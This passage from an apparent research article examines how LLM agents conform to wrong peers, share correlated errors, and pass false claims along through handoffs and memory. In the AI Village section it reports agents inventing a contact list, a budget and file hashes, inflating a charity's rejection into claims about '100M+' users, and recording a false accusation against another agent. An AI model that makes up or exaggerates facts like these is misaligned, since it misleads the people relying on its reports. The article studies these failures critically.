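In the other two columns, the peers are wrong. The peers' good record made four of the five models more likely to go wrong, by a wide margin for Llama3-70B and GPT-4o. For Llama3-70B, the loss grew from 33.9% after one earlier round to 44.4% after five. We would expect this if the model took the peers' earlier success as a reason to believe them.

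Small models adopted peers' wrong answers much more often than large ones. Qwen2-7B abandoned 95.3% of its right answers for peers' wrong ones in a single round, compared with 28.9% for the 72-billion-parameter version. The smaller model also accepted its peers' answer in 98.7% of the cases where it had been wrong and they were right, so it seems to have agreed with them almost regardless of whether they were correct.

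The models' own explanations did little to show why they had followed the group. Llama3-70B's explanations mentioned the others' influence in 160 of 254 cases, but Qwen2-72B's did so in only 7 of 260. A model writes such an explanation after it has answered, so the explanation may not describe what caused the answer.

BenchForm counts any wrong answer as conformity, even one that no peer gave. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) kept only questions that a model had answered correctly on its own, and counted only switches to the majority's wrong answer. They tested twelve open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on nine tasks, from a text version of Asch's lines to logical deduction. Seven scripted peers each gave an answer letter without justification.

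The models adopted the majority's answer in 13.3% of trials on average. The six models that could solve at least 70% of the questions alone conformed in 10.4% of trials, well below the 32% Asch found. But Asch's students could solve practically every trial alone, so the lower rate doesn't show that the models are more independent than people on comparable tasks. On the text version of Asch's line task, five of the twelve models exceeded 32%, and all five had 8 billion parameters or fewer.

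Models generally conformed most on the tasks they found hardest. The rank correlation between a task's difficulty for the other eleven models and a model's conformity on it averaged 0.48. Some of this is probably due to lucky guesses, which give a model no good reason to keep its answer. A model that guesses on four-option questions will be right a quarter of the time, and the questions it gets right then enter the experiment as ones it could solve.

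Models also differed from people in their response to an ally. Asch's students needed just one other dissenter to give up the wrong answer, but when one peer gave the right answer, the models' average conformity stayed about the same, at 14.1%. The four models with at least 27 billion parameters conformed slightly less, but five of the smaller ones conformed more. Small and medium models mostly gave up the wrong answer only when its supporters were close to being outnumbered, so they seem to have been responding to how many peers supported each answer.

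Having the models explain their reasoning before they answered reduced conformity from 13.3% to 6.7%. But the peers in this experiment gave no reasons for their answers, and peers that give reasons can be harder to resist.

Xu, An and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, tested thirteen models against peers that invent evidence. Their benchmark, ManBench, has 4,838 questions and takes its name from the Mandela effect, the widespread false memory that Nelson Mandela died in prison in the 1980s. In one version, the peers agree on a falsehood and support it. In another, they play five roles, including an expert who endorses the falsehood and a sceptic who gradually accepts it.

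The simple group overturned between 15% (Claude 4 Sonnet) and 69% (Qwen3-32B) of a model's right answers. The group with roles overturned more for nine of the thirteen models, and its rate ranged from 31% for GPT-5 to 99% for Llama-3.1-8B. In both groups, the peers were instructed to promote a falsehood. The results therefore show how far a well-supported false claim can move a model, but they are weak evidence of how often honest agents would produce one. All thirteen models are also more than a year old.

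Xu and colleagues then tested whether the false belief outlasted the conversation. They gave the model a short summary of the discussion as background in a new conversation, with no peers present. When the summary came from the simple group's discussion, GPT-5 lost only 3% of its right answers, compared with 27% during the discussion itself. GPT-4o still lost 37%, compared with 46%, and Llama-3.1-8B lost 85%, up from 62%. Pressure from a group that is present cannot fully explain why GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B gave up right answers, since they also did so after seeing only the summary.

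The results for the group with roles are harder to use here. GPT-5 reportedly lost only 1.7% of its right answers after the summary, but its published error rate rose from 17.6% to 39.3%. These figures cannot both be correct for the same set of questions.

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) studied real debates with no scripted peers. Ten copies of a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters debated hard mathematics and science questions for three rounds. Across several models and settings, agents adopted the group's most common answer up to 85.5% of the time, and peers' reasoning unsettled previously correct answers at a rate of up to 70.0%. Conformity was already high when each agent read only two others. The most common answer may be right, but debate was never more accurate than letting the agents revise their answers alone, and it used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens.

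### Changes that happen without any peers

An agent asked the same question twice may change its answer even if it has read nothing new. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 difficult multiple-choice questions, and the analysis covers 1,040 on which they disagreed, giving 5,200 cases of one agent answering one question.

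Each agent then answered again in three separate conversations that started from its first answer. In the first it was asked to reconsider and saw nothing from its peers. In the second it saw their answers, and in the third their answers and reasoning. Because the conversations ran in parallel, the researchers could sort the changes:

- If the agent changed its answer after reconsidering alone, they counted the case as instability.
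- If it kept its answer alone but switched to a peer's after seeing the bare answers, they counted it as strict conformity.
- If it kept its answer in both of those conversations but adopted a peer's once it saw the reasoning, they counted the change as due to reasoning.

Agents changed their answer in 37% of cases without seeing any peer. Of the cases that stayed stable, 29.3% met the definition of strict conformity. In a further 487 cases, the agent changed its answer only when it saw the reasoning, going from right to wrong in 166 and from wrong to right in 146.

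In about 1,918 cases, the agent began with a correct answer. In 452 of these (24%), it changed to a wrong answer when it reconsidered without seeing the other agents' answers. In the remaining 1,466 cases, the agent was still correct before it saw what the others had chosen, and in 295 of them (20%) it then switched to a peer's wrong answer. Someone who compared only the answers before and after a debate would have attributed both kinds of error to the debate.

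The 20% may still be too high. An agent that kept its answer once when asked to reconsider might have changed it on another try. Its peers were copies of the same model, so their answers likely included the one it might have switched to by chance. The rate of instability also depends on the wording of the request. On another set of questions, agents changed 8.8% of their answers after a neutral request to answer again and 16.7% after an explicit request to reconsider. On the original questions, agents built on DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of their answers without peers, and those built on Qwen3-Plus changed 74%.

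### What in a message changes the answer

Hao and colleagues tested what makes a wrong answer persuasive by having a single peer give agents the same wrong answer in four forms. The peer stated only the answer, asserted that it was correct, added general text that did nothing to solve the problem, or gave a plausible but wrong argument for it. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the agent adopted the wrong answer.

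| What the peer wrote | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The answer alone | 64.4 | 20.0 | 23.4 |
| An assertion that it is correct | 64.8 | 23.8 | 37.8 |
| The answer with general text | 78.2 | 11.8 | 36.4 |
| A plausible wrong argument | 87.0 | 37.2 | 54.4 |

All three models adopted the wrong answer most often when the peer gave an argument for it. Compared with an assertion, general text made GPT-4o more likely to adopt the answer and DeepSeek-V4-Flash less likely. GPT-4o therefore seems to have responded partly to text that only resembled reasoning.

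These rates are far higher than in an ordinary debate. The researchers chose the 500 cases from questions on which GPT-4o had already shown signs of giving way to a wrong argument. They also assigned each agent a correct first answer, though the agent had given that answer itself in only about half of the cases. The longer messages may have been more persuasive because of their length. In the debates of Becker and colleagues, by contrast, an agent that could quote a false passage was no more persuasive than any other dissenter.

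Batra and colleagues split real messages into the peer's answer and its reasoning to measure the effect of each. They measured a model's odds of choosing Y over X after it had answered X and then read a peer that answered Y. With Qwen3.5-9B, the peer's answer alone multiplied these odds by about 1.8, and its reasoning without the final line multiplied them by about 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, reasoning accounts for 69% of the combined effect for Qwen and 60% for Gemma-4-E4B. Some of the effect of reasoning may still come from the answer, since reasoning usually reveals the answer it leads to, but Zhao and colleagues found that reasoning matters even with every mention of the answer removed.

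Agents also responded to how the prompt described a peer. Batra and colleagues described the same peer as a professor or a member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown record on similar questions. Changing the record from poor to strong multiplied the odds of adopting the peer's answer by 1.8 for Qwen, 2.4 for Llama-3.1-8B and 6.7 for Gemma. Changing the description from member of the public to professor multiplied the odds by 1.1, 1.0 and 2.2 respectively. All three models were less likely to adopt an answer from a professor with a poor record than from a peer with no description.

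An agent gives its own earlier answer extra weight because the answer is labelled as its own. When the researchers swapped the labels, so that a peer's text appeared as the agent's own last response, the odds moved towards that text by a factor of 2.1 to 3.7. Moving the text to a different place in the prompt had little effect. Similarly, the students became more independent once they had written down their own judgement. Agents in a debate normally see their own earlier answers, but Soffer and colleagues did not show models theirs, so this effect was absent from their experiment.

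#### Deciding before explaining

The reasoning an agent writes in a debate may not explain why it changed its answer, because the agent often favors the new answer before writing any reasoning. Batra and colleagues took cases where an agent was about to change its answer and made it choose immediately, without reasoning first. In debate, this immediate choice matched the eventual new answer in 65.4% of cases for Qwen, 52.4% for Llama and 48.5% for Gemma. When agents reconsidered alone, the figures were 22.3%, 35.4% and 12.6%.

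In many cases, then, the written reasoning followed a choice the model was already inclined to make, though that choice could still change. When the researchers inserted reasoning that Qwen had written for an unrelated question, the difference between debate and solitary reconsideration shrank from 43 percentage points to 4.6. Neutral filler of the same length barely changed the difference.

An agent that chooses its peer's answer before writing any reasoning may still have responded to the peer's argument, because the model processes that argument as it reads. Debate also puts the new answer in the prompt, whereas an agent that reconsiders alone often has to work one out. Still, a transcript in which an agent explains why its peer is right is weak evidence that the explanation convinced it.

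### When is it rational to defer?

Giving way to peers may be a sensible policy even if it sometimes costs an agent a right answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers. An agent is right with probability p, each of n peers is right with probability q, and all of them err independently. If the peers unanimously disagree with the agent, their answer is more likely to be correct when

(q / (1 − q))ⁿ > p / (1 − p).

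An agent that is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1 in favor of its answer. If two peers that are each right 70% of the time independently agree on a different answer, the odds for theirs are about 5.4 to 1, and the agent should keep its own. If three such peers agree, the odds are 12.7 to 1, and the agent should switch, even though each peer is less reliable than the agent. But if two of the three copied the third, the odds are only 2.3 to 1, and the agent should keep its own answer.

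An experiment in which the peers are always wrong can show only the harm of deferring to them. Deutsch and Gerard similarly argued that if the students in Asch's experiments had closed their eyes, they could reasonably have staked their lives on the answer of a unanimous group that was trying to be correct.

Several results fit this account. Models yield more on tasks they find hard, and they give more weight to peers with a good record. Hao and colleagues also found that yielding helped more often than it hurt when at least one peer had the right answer. After adjusting for how many peers supported the agent's first answer, they found that 33% of wrong agents switched to a right answer after seeing only their peers' answers, while 24% of right agents switched to a wrong one. On the disputed questions, agents that saw their peers' full reasoning were right 45.9% of the time, compared with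 42.2% when they reconsidered alone. The group's majority vote did not improve, scoring 77.35% over all 4,900 questions in both cases.

Agreement among peers is weaker evidence when their errors are not independent. The peers in these debates were copies of one model, and Kim and colleagues found that even different models often choose the same wrong option. In another test, by Hao and colleagues, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 5.6% when none of four peers had the right answer to 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. An agent that relies this heavily on how many peers agree will be badly misled when several of them share the same mistake.

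Models also respond to cues that carry no evidence about the right answer, such as arbitrary group labels. Soffer and colleagues told a model that it belonged to Group Blue and labelled its seven peers as Blue or Green. Its rate of conformity to a wrong majority was 16.4% when the majority came from its own group, 4.2% when it came from the other group, and 13.3% when there were no groups. When the model reasoned before answering, the gap shrank, with rates of 8.0% for its own group and 4.8% for the other.

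A correct ally from the other group raised the model's conformity to its own group from 16.7% to 21.4%, averaged over three ways of dividing the agents into groups. This is the opposite of the expected effect, since one more vote for the right answer should have made the wrong one less credible.

The origin of this habit is less clear. Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute it to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user, which training on human approval encourages. Soffer and colleagues doubt this, because a peer is not the user whose approval the training rewarded. A general tendency to agree would also not explain why a model follows a majority labelled Green less than an unlabelled one. They think it more likely that models learned the pattern from human writing, in which people often trust insiders and doubt outsiders. However, all twelve of their models had been instruction-tuned. Running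 the same test on models before and after that tuning would help separate the two explanations.

Rational deference and blind conformity differ in what changes an agent's answer. An agent that weighs evidence should be less willing to change its answer when it has stronger evidence for it, and more willing when its peers have better track records. It should not be influenced by a group's colour or whether votes are secret. If three peers copied the same answer, it should count them as one source.

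None of these experiments tested that last prediction. A researcher could show an agent the same three messages twice, once with a note that the peers had worked separately and once with a note that two of them had copied the third. The peers should be right as often as the prompt says they are, so that yielding can improve the agent's accuracy. With the numbers in the example above, a rational agent would switch in the first case and keep its answer in the second, while an agent that conforms blindly would switch in both.

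## How much independent evidence is left once the agents agree?

When three agents give the same answer after a debate, they may have reached it independently, or two may have copied the third. Neither a reader of the result nor another agent in the debate can tell which from the agreement alone. This matters because a majority vote corrects errors only when the voters make them separately.

### Why a vote needs separate errors

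Suppose three agents each answer 80% of questions correctly and err independently. All three are right on 51.2% of questions (0.8³), and exactly two are right on another 38.4% (3 × 0.8² × 0.2), so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. A majority of five such agents is right 94.2% of the time. But if the three agents always err on the same questions, their majority is right 80% of the time, the same as a single agent.

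The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, covers a choice between two options, one of them correct. If voters err independently and each has the same chance, above one half, of being right, the majority's chance of being right rises towards 100% as the group grows.

Voters who are kept apart can still make correlated errors, because those errors can have a common cause. *Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) gives the example of jurors who see more good in a defendant when the weather is sunny. Because the same weather affects them all, their verdicts are correlated even if they never speak to one another.

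Common causes like these limit how accurate a vote can be, however many agents take part. Suppose one question in ten misleads all the agents in the same way. Each agent is right 12.5% of the time on those questions and 87.5% of the time on the rest, which makes it right 80% of the time overall. A vote of three agents is right 86.6% of the time. Adding more agents brings the accuracy closer to 90% but no higher, because even a very large group that gets nearly all the ordinary questions right still gets nearly all the misleading ones wrong.

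### Counting effective voters

We can express the loss as a number of effective independent voters, the number of independent voters whose combined evidence equals that of the group. For n agents, it is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Here ρ is the correlation between two agents' errors, averaged over every pair of agents. We calculate each correlation across the questions, scoring an answer 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. A ρ of 0 means that one agent's errors don't help predict another's, and a ρ of 1 means that the agents are always right or wrong together.

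The formula comes from survey statistics. The average of n independent scores, each with variance σ², has variance σ²/n. When the scores are correlated, this variance is multiplied by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, and n_eff is the number of independent scores whose average would have the same variance.

With a correlation of ρ = 0.5, three agents count as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 1.5 independent voters, and seven count as 7 / (1 + 6 × 0.5) = 1.75. The four extra agents add a quarter of a voter. As the group grows, the number approaches 1/ρ, so at this correlation no group counts as more than two independent voters.

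The formula does not predict how accurate a vote will be. In both invented groups below, each agent is right on 80 of 100 questions and every pair of agents has ρ = 0.5, so both groups have 1.5 effective voters.

| Out of 100 questions | First group | Second group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three right | 72 | 64 |
| One wrong | 0 | 24 |
| Two wrong | 24 | 0 |
| All three wrong | 4 | 12 |
| Majority right | 72 | 88 |

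In the first group, most errors are made by two agents at once, who then outvote the third. When an agent in the second group is wrong, it is usually the only one, and the other two outvote it. The second group's majority answer is therefore correct much more often, even though all three of its agents are wrong together three times as often as in the first group.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proved that for three or more models, pairwise correlation does not determine how often all of them fail at once. That rate limits every method that picks one of the models' answers, because when all of them are wrong, there is no right answer to pick. Such a failure also breaks any guarantee that relies on a limit to how many models fail. In a test of 67 models from 21 providers, all of them failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%), while a statistical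 model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. Seventeen is a small count, though, and a few faulty answer keys could explain part of the difference.

A low number of effective voters isn't necessarily bad. If a debate corrected nearly every minority error, its agents would also end up right or wrong together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes deliberation as a trade-off: group members become more alike, but each can draw on more sources. We also have to measure accuracy to tell whether the trade-off was worthwhile.

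### What remains after a debate

Batra and colleagues measured both in groups of three copies of one model. They compared debate with solitary reflection, in which the same agents answer the same questions for the same number of rounds without seeing one another's responses.

After three rounds, debate had raised accuracy over the initial vote by about one percentage point or less. The share of questions on which all three agents gave the same wrong answer increased more. With Qwen3.5-9B, it was 6.6% after reflection and 9.8% after debate. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 11.8% and 19.2%, and with Gemma-4-E4B the share was 3.6 points higher after debate.

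By the end of a debate, most of the group's errors were unanimous. The Qwen majority was wrong on 10.8% of questions, and all the agents agreed on a wrong answer on 9.8%, so about nine tenths of the majority's errors were unanimous. For Llama, the share was 86%. A user who checks an answer only when the agents disagree would miss most of these errors.

When a debate began with a two-to-one split and ended in a unanimous error, two agents had usually been wrong from the start, unlike in the tank example, where one wrong agent persuaded two right ones. Batra and colleagues looked at debates that began with such a split and ended in agreement. The final answer was the one two agents had started with in 76% of cases for Qwen, 73% for Llama and 83% for Gemma. Among the debates that ended in a wrong answer, the shares were 76%, 80% and 84%. Where two agents had started with that wrong answer, an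 immediate vote would have been wrong too, and the debate removed the dissent. This helps explain how unanimous errors can become so much more common while accuracy hardly changes.

In the copying model above, agents that copy one another at random also settle on the initial majority's answer two thirds of the time. The observed shares are somewhat higher, but the 95% interval for Llama is 67% to 80%, so its agents may have settled on that answer no more often than agents copying at random would.

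When the majority started out wrong, communication made the error harder to correct. After communicating, both Qwen and Llama groups agreed unanimously on the majority's wrong answer 76% of the time, compared with 54% for Qwen and 43% for Llama after reflection.

#### Twelve rounds

The agents also went through twelve rounds on 600 of the questions. Where their first answers had differed, 94% to 99% of the debating groups were unanimous by the end, compared with 35% to 37% of the groups whose agents reflected alone. Three debating agents were then worth 1.02 to 1.07 effective voters, depending on the model, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for three reflecting agents.

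Most of this agreement came early. In 70% to 90% of the debating groups, no agent changed its answer after the first exchange. The later rounds mainly added text, so an answer agreed on after a long discussion isn't much better supported than one agreed on after a short discussion.

The twelve-round figures cover only questions on which the agents initially disagreed, so they leave out those on which all three agents gave the same wrong answer from the beginning. This makes the agents look more independent at the start than they usually are. Over all questions with a reference answer, the three debating agents were equivalent to 1.07 independent voters after three rounds with every model, and the reflecting agents were equivalent to only 1.27 to 1.62.

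The "errors" in these experiments also differ in kind. For some questions the reference answer is a fact, but for others it is a moral judgement or a behaviour such as refusing a harmful request.

### Shared errors before anyone speaks

Even agents that never communicated provided far less evidence than three independent voters would. We might expect copies of one model to share errors, but Kim and colleagues found that different models on the HELM leaderboard share many too.

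Kim and colleagues also examined which pairs of models most often chose the same wrong option. Two models from the same company agreed on errors about 2 points more often than other pairs, after adjusting for accuracy. Agreement was about 5.5 points higher when either model's accuracy was one standard deviation higher. On this leaderboard, choosing models from different companies removes only a small part of the overlap, and choosing more accurate models tends to increase it. Kim and colleagues note that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although some are closer to correct and more accurate models may choose them more often for that reason.

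In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much shared errors weaken a majority vote. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent voters. By the formula behind that estimate, adding more similar models could never raise the figure above about 2.6. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Independent voters with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%.

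Unanimity was also weaker evidence than it appeared. The nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 29 of those. Nine independent voters with the same accuracy would almost never all agree on a wrong answer. Differences in item difficulty, measured by how much human annotators disagreed, explained only about 7% of the shortfall in accuracy, or 13.5% when the items were divided more finely.

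However, some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators, and a third of the items came from those the annotators disagreed on most. If several models prefer the same defensible minority reading, Kohli's method counts that reading as a shared error.

Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors can overlap even more. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better response in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so together they provide as much evidence as 1.41 independent voters. This estimate is imprecise because the models made few errors, and its 95% interval corresponds to roughly 1.3 to 1.6 voters. The correlation among six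 frontier models barely changed when the researchers adjusted for how hard the questions were for weaker models, though this adjustment may miss questions that are hard mainly for strong models.

Errors overlapped much less between strong and weak models, with an average correlation of 0.07. Combining the six frontier models with five small open-weight ones gave 3.83 effective voters, but the majority vote of this mixed group was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models, which had 1.41 effective voters. On a second set of 300 pairs, about safety, the mixed group did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%. Adding weaker models improves a vote only if the gain in independence outweighs their lower accuracy.

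The overlap is even stronger in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Earlier research found that 0.1 to 0.3 is typical of people in a crowd. By the formula, the three models would be worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. But when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, which raises the correlation even if the models share no flaw. The human figures come from different questions, so we can't use them to tell how much of the 0.77 comes from such events.

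### Telling contagion from common cause

All the correlations in the last section arose without communication. If we compared debaters with perfectly independent voters, we would therefore attribute to the debate errors the agents already shared. An exposure-matched baseline avoids this mistake.

This follows from a principle that Dietrich and Spiekermann use to analyse opinions: if two things don't affect each other, any correlation between them comes from their common causes. The errors of agents that never communicate can therefore be correlated only through common causes, such as training data or the wording of the prompt, so there is no need to list every cause, which no one could do. Debaters have the same common causes but also read one another's answers, so any correlation beyond that of agents that never communicate is due to the communication.

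The baseline agents also need as many rounds as the debaters, because agents that reconsider alone may drift towards the same mistake.

The reflection experiment lets us divide the loss of independence between common causes and communication. Over all questions with a reference answer, common causes reduced three voters to the equivalent of between 1.27 and 1.62 independent voters, and debate reduced them further to 1.07. The group had therefore lost 1.4 to 1.7 voters to common causes before the agents read one another's answers, and had little independence left. Communication removed another 0.2 to 0.6.

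By the same comparison, Qwen's unanimous error rate is 6.6% without communication and 9.8% after debate, so communication accounts for a net increase equal to about a third of its unanimous errors after debate. For Llama, the share is about two fifths. Communication may have caused more of these errors than that, because debate also corrects some errors that the agents would have shared anyway, which offsets part of the increase.

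These proportions apply to copies of one model. A group of models with less correlated errors starts with more independent evidence, so it could lose more in a debate. Hossain and colleagues' mixed group would be a good test, since its eleven members were equivalent to 3.83 independent voters before any discussion.

A researcher could diagnose a particular wrong answer by running the same agents on that question many times without letting them communicate. If they usually reach the same wrong answer alone, the error more likely has a shared cause. If they rarely do, and the debate log shows the answer passing from one agent to the others, the error probably spread through the debate.

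## How do errors spread through shared summaries, memory and handoffs?

In a debate, every agent has the original question and can check a peer's answer against it. Agents that divide a long task among themselves often have less information to check against. One agent hands its finished work to the next, or leaves a note in shared memory for the others to read later, and the note may omit where the result came from. Nobody asks the receiving agent whether it agrees with the result, because its job is to do the next step.

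Suppose agent B in the tank example writes a note saying "the tank takes 16 minutes to fill" and passes it to an agent that sets the pump's timer. The receiving agent can't find the mistake, because the note doesn't mention the water already in the tank. It adopts the error just by setting the timer to 16 minutes.

Agents can also lose track of a source when information changes form. *Visual Multi-Agent System* (2026) describes agents that use text to tell each other what they see in an image. If one agent describes the image wrongly, later agents amplify the error because they rely on the description and pay less attention to the image.

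### One false figure in a company report

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, followed false figures through four agents that write a financial report. A researcher extracts figures from a company's filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns these into prose, and a reviewer checks that the text is consistent. Each agent after the researcher receives only the text that the previous agent wrote.

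In one example, Boeing's cost of goods sold was $63.1 billion, but the researcher agent's text gives it as $71.2 billion. The analyst uses the wrong figure to calculate that costs rose 8.3% in a year. That implies costs of about $65.7 billion the year before, so they had fallen by 4%. The writer then reports "significant cost headwinds" and attributes them to supply chain disruptions. The reviewer has no filings to check against, finds the reasoning sound and approves the report. Correcting only the $71.2 billion figure at this point would leave the report explaining a cost increase that didn't happen.

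Singh and Pawar call the four states of the error raw fact, derived, narrative and invisible. To measure how easily errors can be detected in each state, they used 140 questions about real filings and planted 346 errors in the researcher agent's output. A program changed dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 points. The later agents were not told about the changes and passed the figures on as genuine.

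GPT-4o then looked for the errors at each stage without access to the filings, and a second program compared the numbers with the correct ones. The table shows the percentage of planted errors each found. The last column shows how many of the false figures remained in the text without checking, in a separate run with a different model.

| State of the error | Last agent to write | Found by GPT-4o | Found by the program | Still in the text |
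| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw fact | Researcher | 72.0 | 91.9 | 96.8 |
| Derived | Analyst | 60.4 | 73.1 | 92.2 |
| Narrative | Writer | 53.2 | 65.0 | 65.9 |
| Invisible | Reviewer | 50.9 | 67.1 | 60.7 |

In the final report, 23.7% of the errors were not found by either method. Singh and Pawar count these as having survived undetected, but some may have dropped out of the text. In the separate run, more than a third of the false figures disappeared without any checking, mostly when the writer condensed the analysis. The falling detection rates therefore don't prove that the remaining errors became harder to detect.

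A stronger model helps, but it still misses some errors. When four other models looked for the errors in the researcher's text, the weakest found 51% and the best, Qwen3.5-397B, found 87%. All four found false percentages more often than false dollar amounts. A model can't tell by reasoning alone whether a Boeing cost should be $71.2 billion or $63.1 billion, because both are about equally plausible.

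#### The escape rates

Singh and Pawar also put a checking program, which they call a gate, at each of the three handoffs. They report that the escape rate, the share of errors a gate does not detect, was 24.6% at the first handoff, 48.3% at the second and 89.3% at the third. From the last figure they conclude that nearly 90% of errors are beyond recovery once they are part of a narrative.

This conclusion doesn't follow, because the rates seem to include errors that an earlier gate had already dealt with. If the second gate had caught half of what the first missed, the two would have caught about 88% of the errors, but all three gates together caught only 76.9%. Only about a quarter of the false figures were still in the writer's text when the third gate checked it. That gate detected 10.7% of all the planted errors, which may be as much as two fifths of those it could still have found.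 For the same reason, multiplying the three escape rates doesn't reliably estimate how many errors survive. The product is 10.6%, but the measured figure was 16.2%.

The gates still made a large difference, since 60.7% of the false figures survived without them. With a single check at the end, 58.4% survived, but that check could only report errors, not correct them, so its poor result is weak evidence against late checks. The better argument for checking early is that a checker can compare a raw figure directly with the filing, but must first trace a sentence about cost headwinds back to its figures.

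### Rewriting can also remove errors

In an experiment from June 2026, however, handoffs between models seemed to reduce errors by one measure. Chains of two or three models wrote and revised texts on ten topics, including photosynthesis, black holes and the Roman Empire. The researchers split each text into single claims and estimated how likely each claim was to be false or unsupported. In the three-agent chains, this hallucination score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last, but factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. A single agent working without revision had a hallucination score of 0.417 and an accuracy of 0.792.

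Part of the improvement comes from the choice of models. In the main runs, GPT-5.3 seems to have always written first and Llama-3-70B last, since each model's average score matches the average for its position exactly. Llama might have scored better in any position. In a separate test of all six orders, GPT-5.3 scored about 0.33 when it came last. By that comparison, just over half of the drop from 0.417 to 0.272 comes from rewriting.

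The researchers also tracked how claims changed from one agent to the next. The next agent corrected the claim in 35% of cases and weakened a false one in 19%. It kept a false claim unchanged in 21% of cases and made it worse in 7%. It deleted a claim or corrupted a correct one in another 15%.

The two experiments are compatible, mainly because their agents had different information to check claims against. The agents in the June experiment saw the original prompt and all earlier texts, and they wrote about topics their training data covers well. An agent that knows how photosynthesis works can correct a false sentence about it. Singh and Pawar's analyst could learn Boeing's costs only from the researcher's text.

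The experiments also measured different things, and the share of false claims in a text can fall while some errors survive. Suppose a text makes ten claims, four of them false. The next agent corrects one false claim and deletes another, along with two true ones. Seven claims remain, two of them false, so the share of false claims has fallen from 40% to 29%. But the text now has five true claims instead of six, and a reader who relies on either of the remaining false claims is no better off. In Singh and Pawar's pipeline, rewriting likewise removed many false figures, but others reached the final report.

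### The contact list that never existed

The AI Village is AI Digest's long-running project in which language-model agents, each with its own computer and internet access, pursue open-ended goals and coordinate in a group chat. In spring 2025, four agents were trying to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes how they lost days to a mailing list that one of them had made up.

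OpenAI's o3, which was responsible for finding a venue, had already invented a budget and a phone. It then announced that there was a list of 93 contacts and told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file, and made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93", after the title of the story. Because the file had the right name and number, its emptiness could look like data loss.

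All four agents spent the next four days trying to recover the list before accepting that it had never existed, although several people had repeatedly told them so. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild it from its mailbox and ended up with a list of the agents themselves and the project's help desk. Sonnet did much the same and added three venues it had written to, and o3 eventually added some local media outlets. The event still took place, with 23 guests in a San Francisco park.

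The false belief had also entered the agents' memories, the notes they carry over from one session to the next. In AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, a timeline of the same goal, a staff member tells the agents that no sign-up responses have been lost. He thinks one of them hallucinated the responses "and then you all recorded it to your memory". According to the timeline's summary, written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, o3 also reported SHA-256 hashes, fingerprints calculated from a file's contents, for files that didn't exist. AI Digest warns that the summary may contain inaccuracies.

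Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reports that each agent spent more than eight hours on the search, and attributes the spread to "sycophantic agreement". Agreement may explain why the other agents accepted the list at first, but their memories help explain why they kept believing in it. At the start of a new session, each agent could read about the list in its own notes, and any agent it asked could have the same entry. The four records would seem to confirm each other independently, although all of them came from o3.

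Tekofsky cautions that the Village shows only that such things can happen, since it has one copy of each agent and no control group. The organisers eventually removed o3 after it had repeatedly spread made-up information for months. By late 2025, newer models made up less information and stayed on task longer.

### What gets lost in a summary

Newer agents in the Village still write false things into memory. In the 2026 field account *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich explains that after 40 actions, an agent decides what to add to its notes. When the notes get too long, the agent replaces them with a summary. Within a session, agents often notice that something doesn't match and check their logs. But after several summaries, all that is left may be a note that an issue "has been resolved", without the doubts the agent had when it wrote the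 note.

A claim can also become more exaggerated as agents reuse it. In late 2025, agents built a website that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite, probably automated rejection. The agents treated the reply as proof that the website was useful, and recorded it in memory as something to include in all future messages. By the end of the campaign, they were telling other organisations that Heifer's teams used the website to check the eligibility of "100M+" people.

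The 2026 case comes from a game the agents were building together, in which some of them secretly acted as saboteurs. An agent called Claude Code had a technical failure, and the others voted it out. The next day, a staff member confirmed that the failure was real. The agents acknowledged this but let their vote stand, and one recorded in memory that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues". Anyone relying on that note would believe the opposite of what the staff member had said.

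In the same game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced in the chat that it was a saboteur, then denied it. Claude Opus 4.6 produced the logs with the time of the message, but other agents began to doubt the logs. The agent that had first noticed the confession apologised for "amplifying unverified information". The game allowed deception, so this wasn't a benign group and the agents had some reason to distrust one another, but the agents that gave up a correct belief weren't deceiving anyone themselves.

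### When a copy counts as a second source

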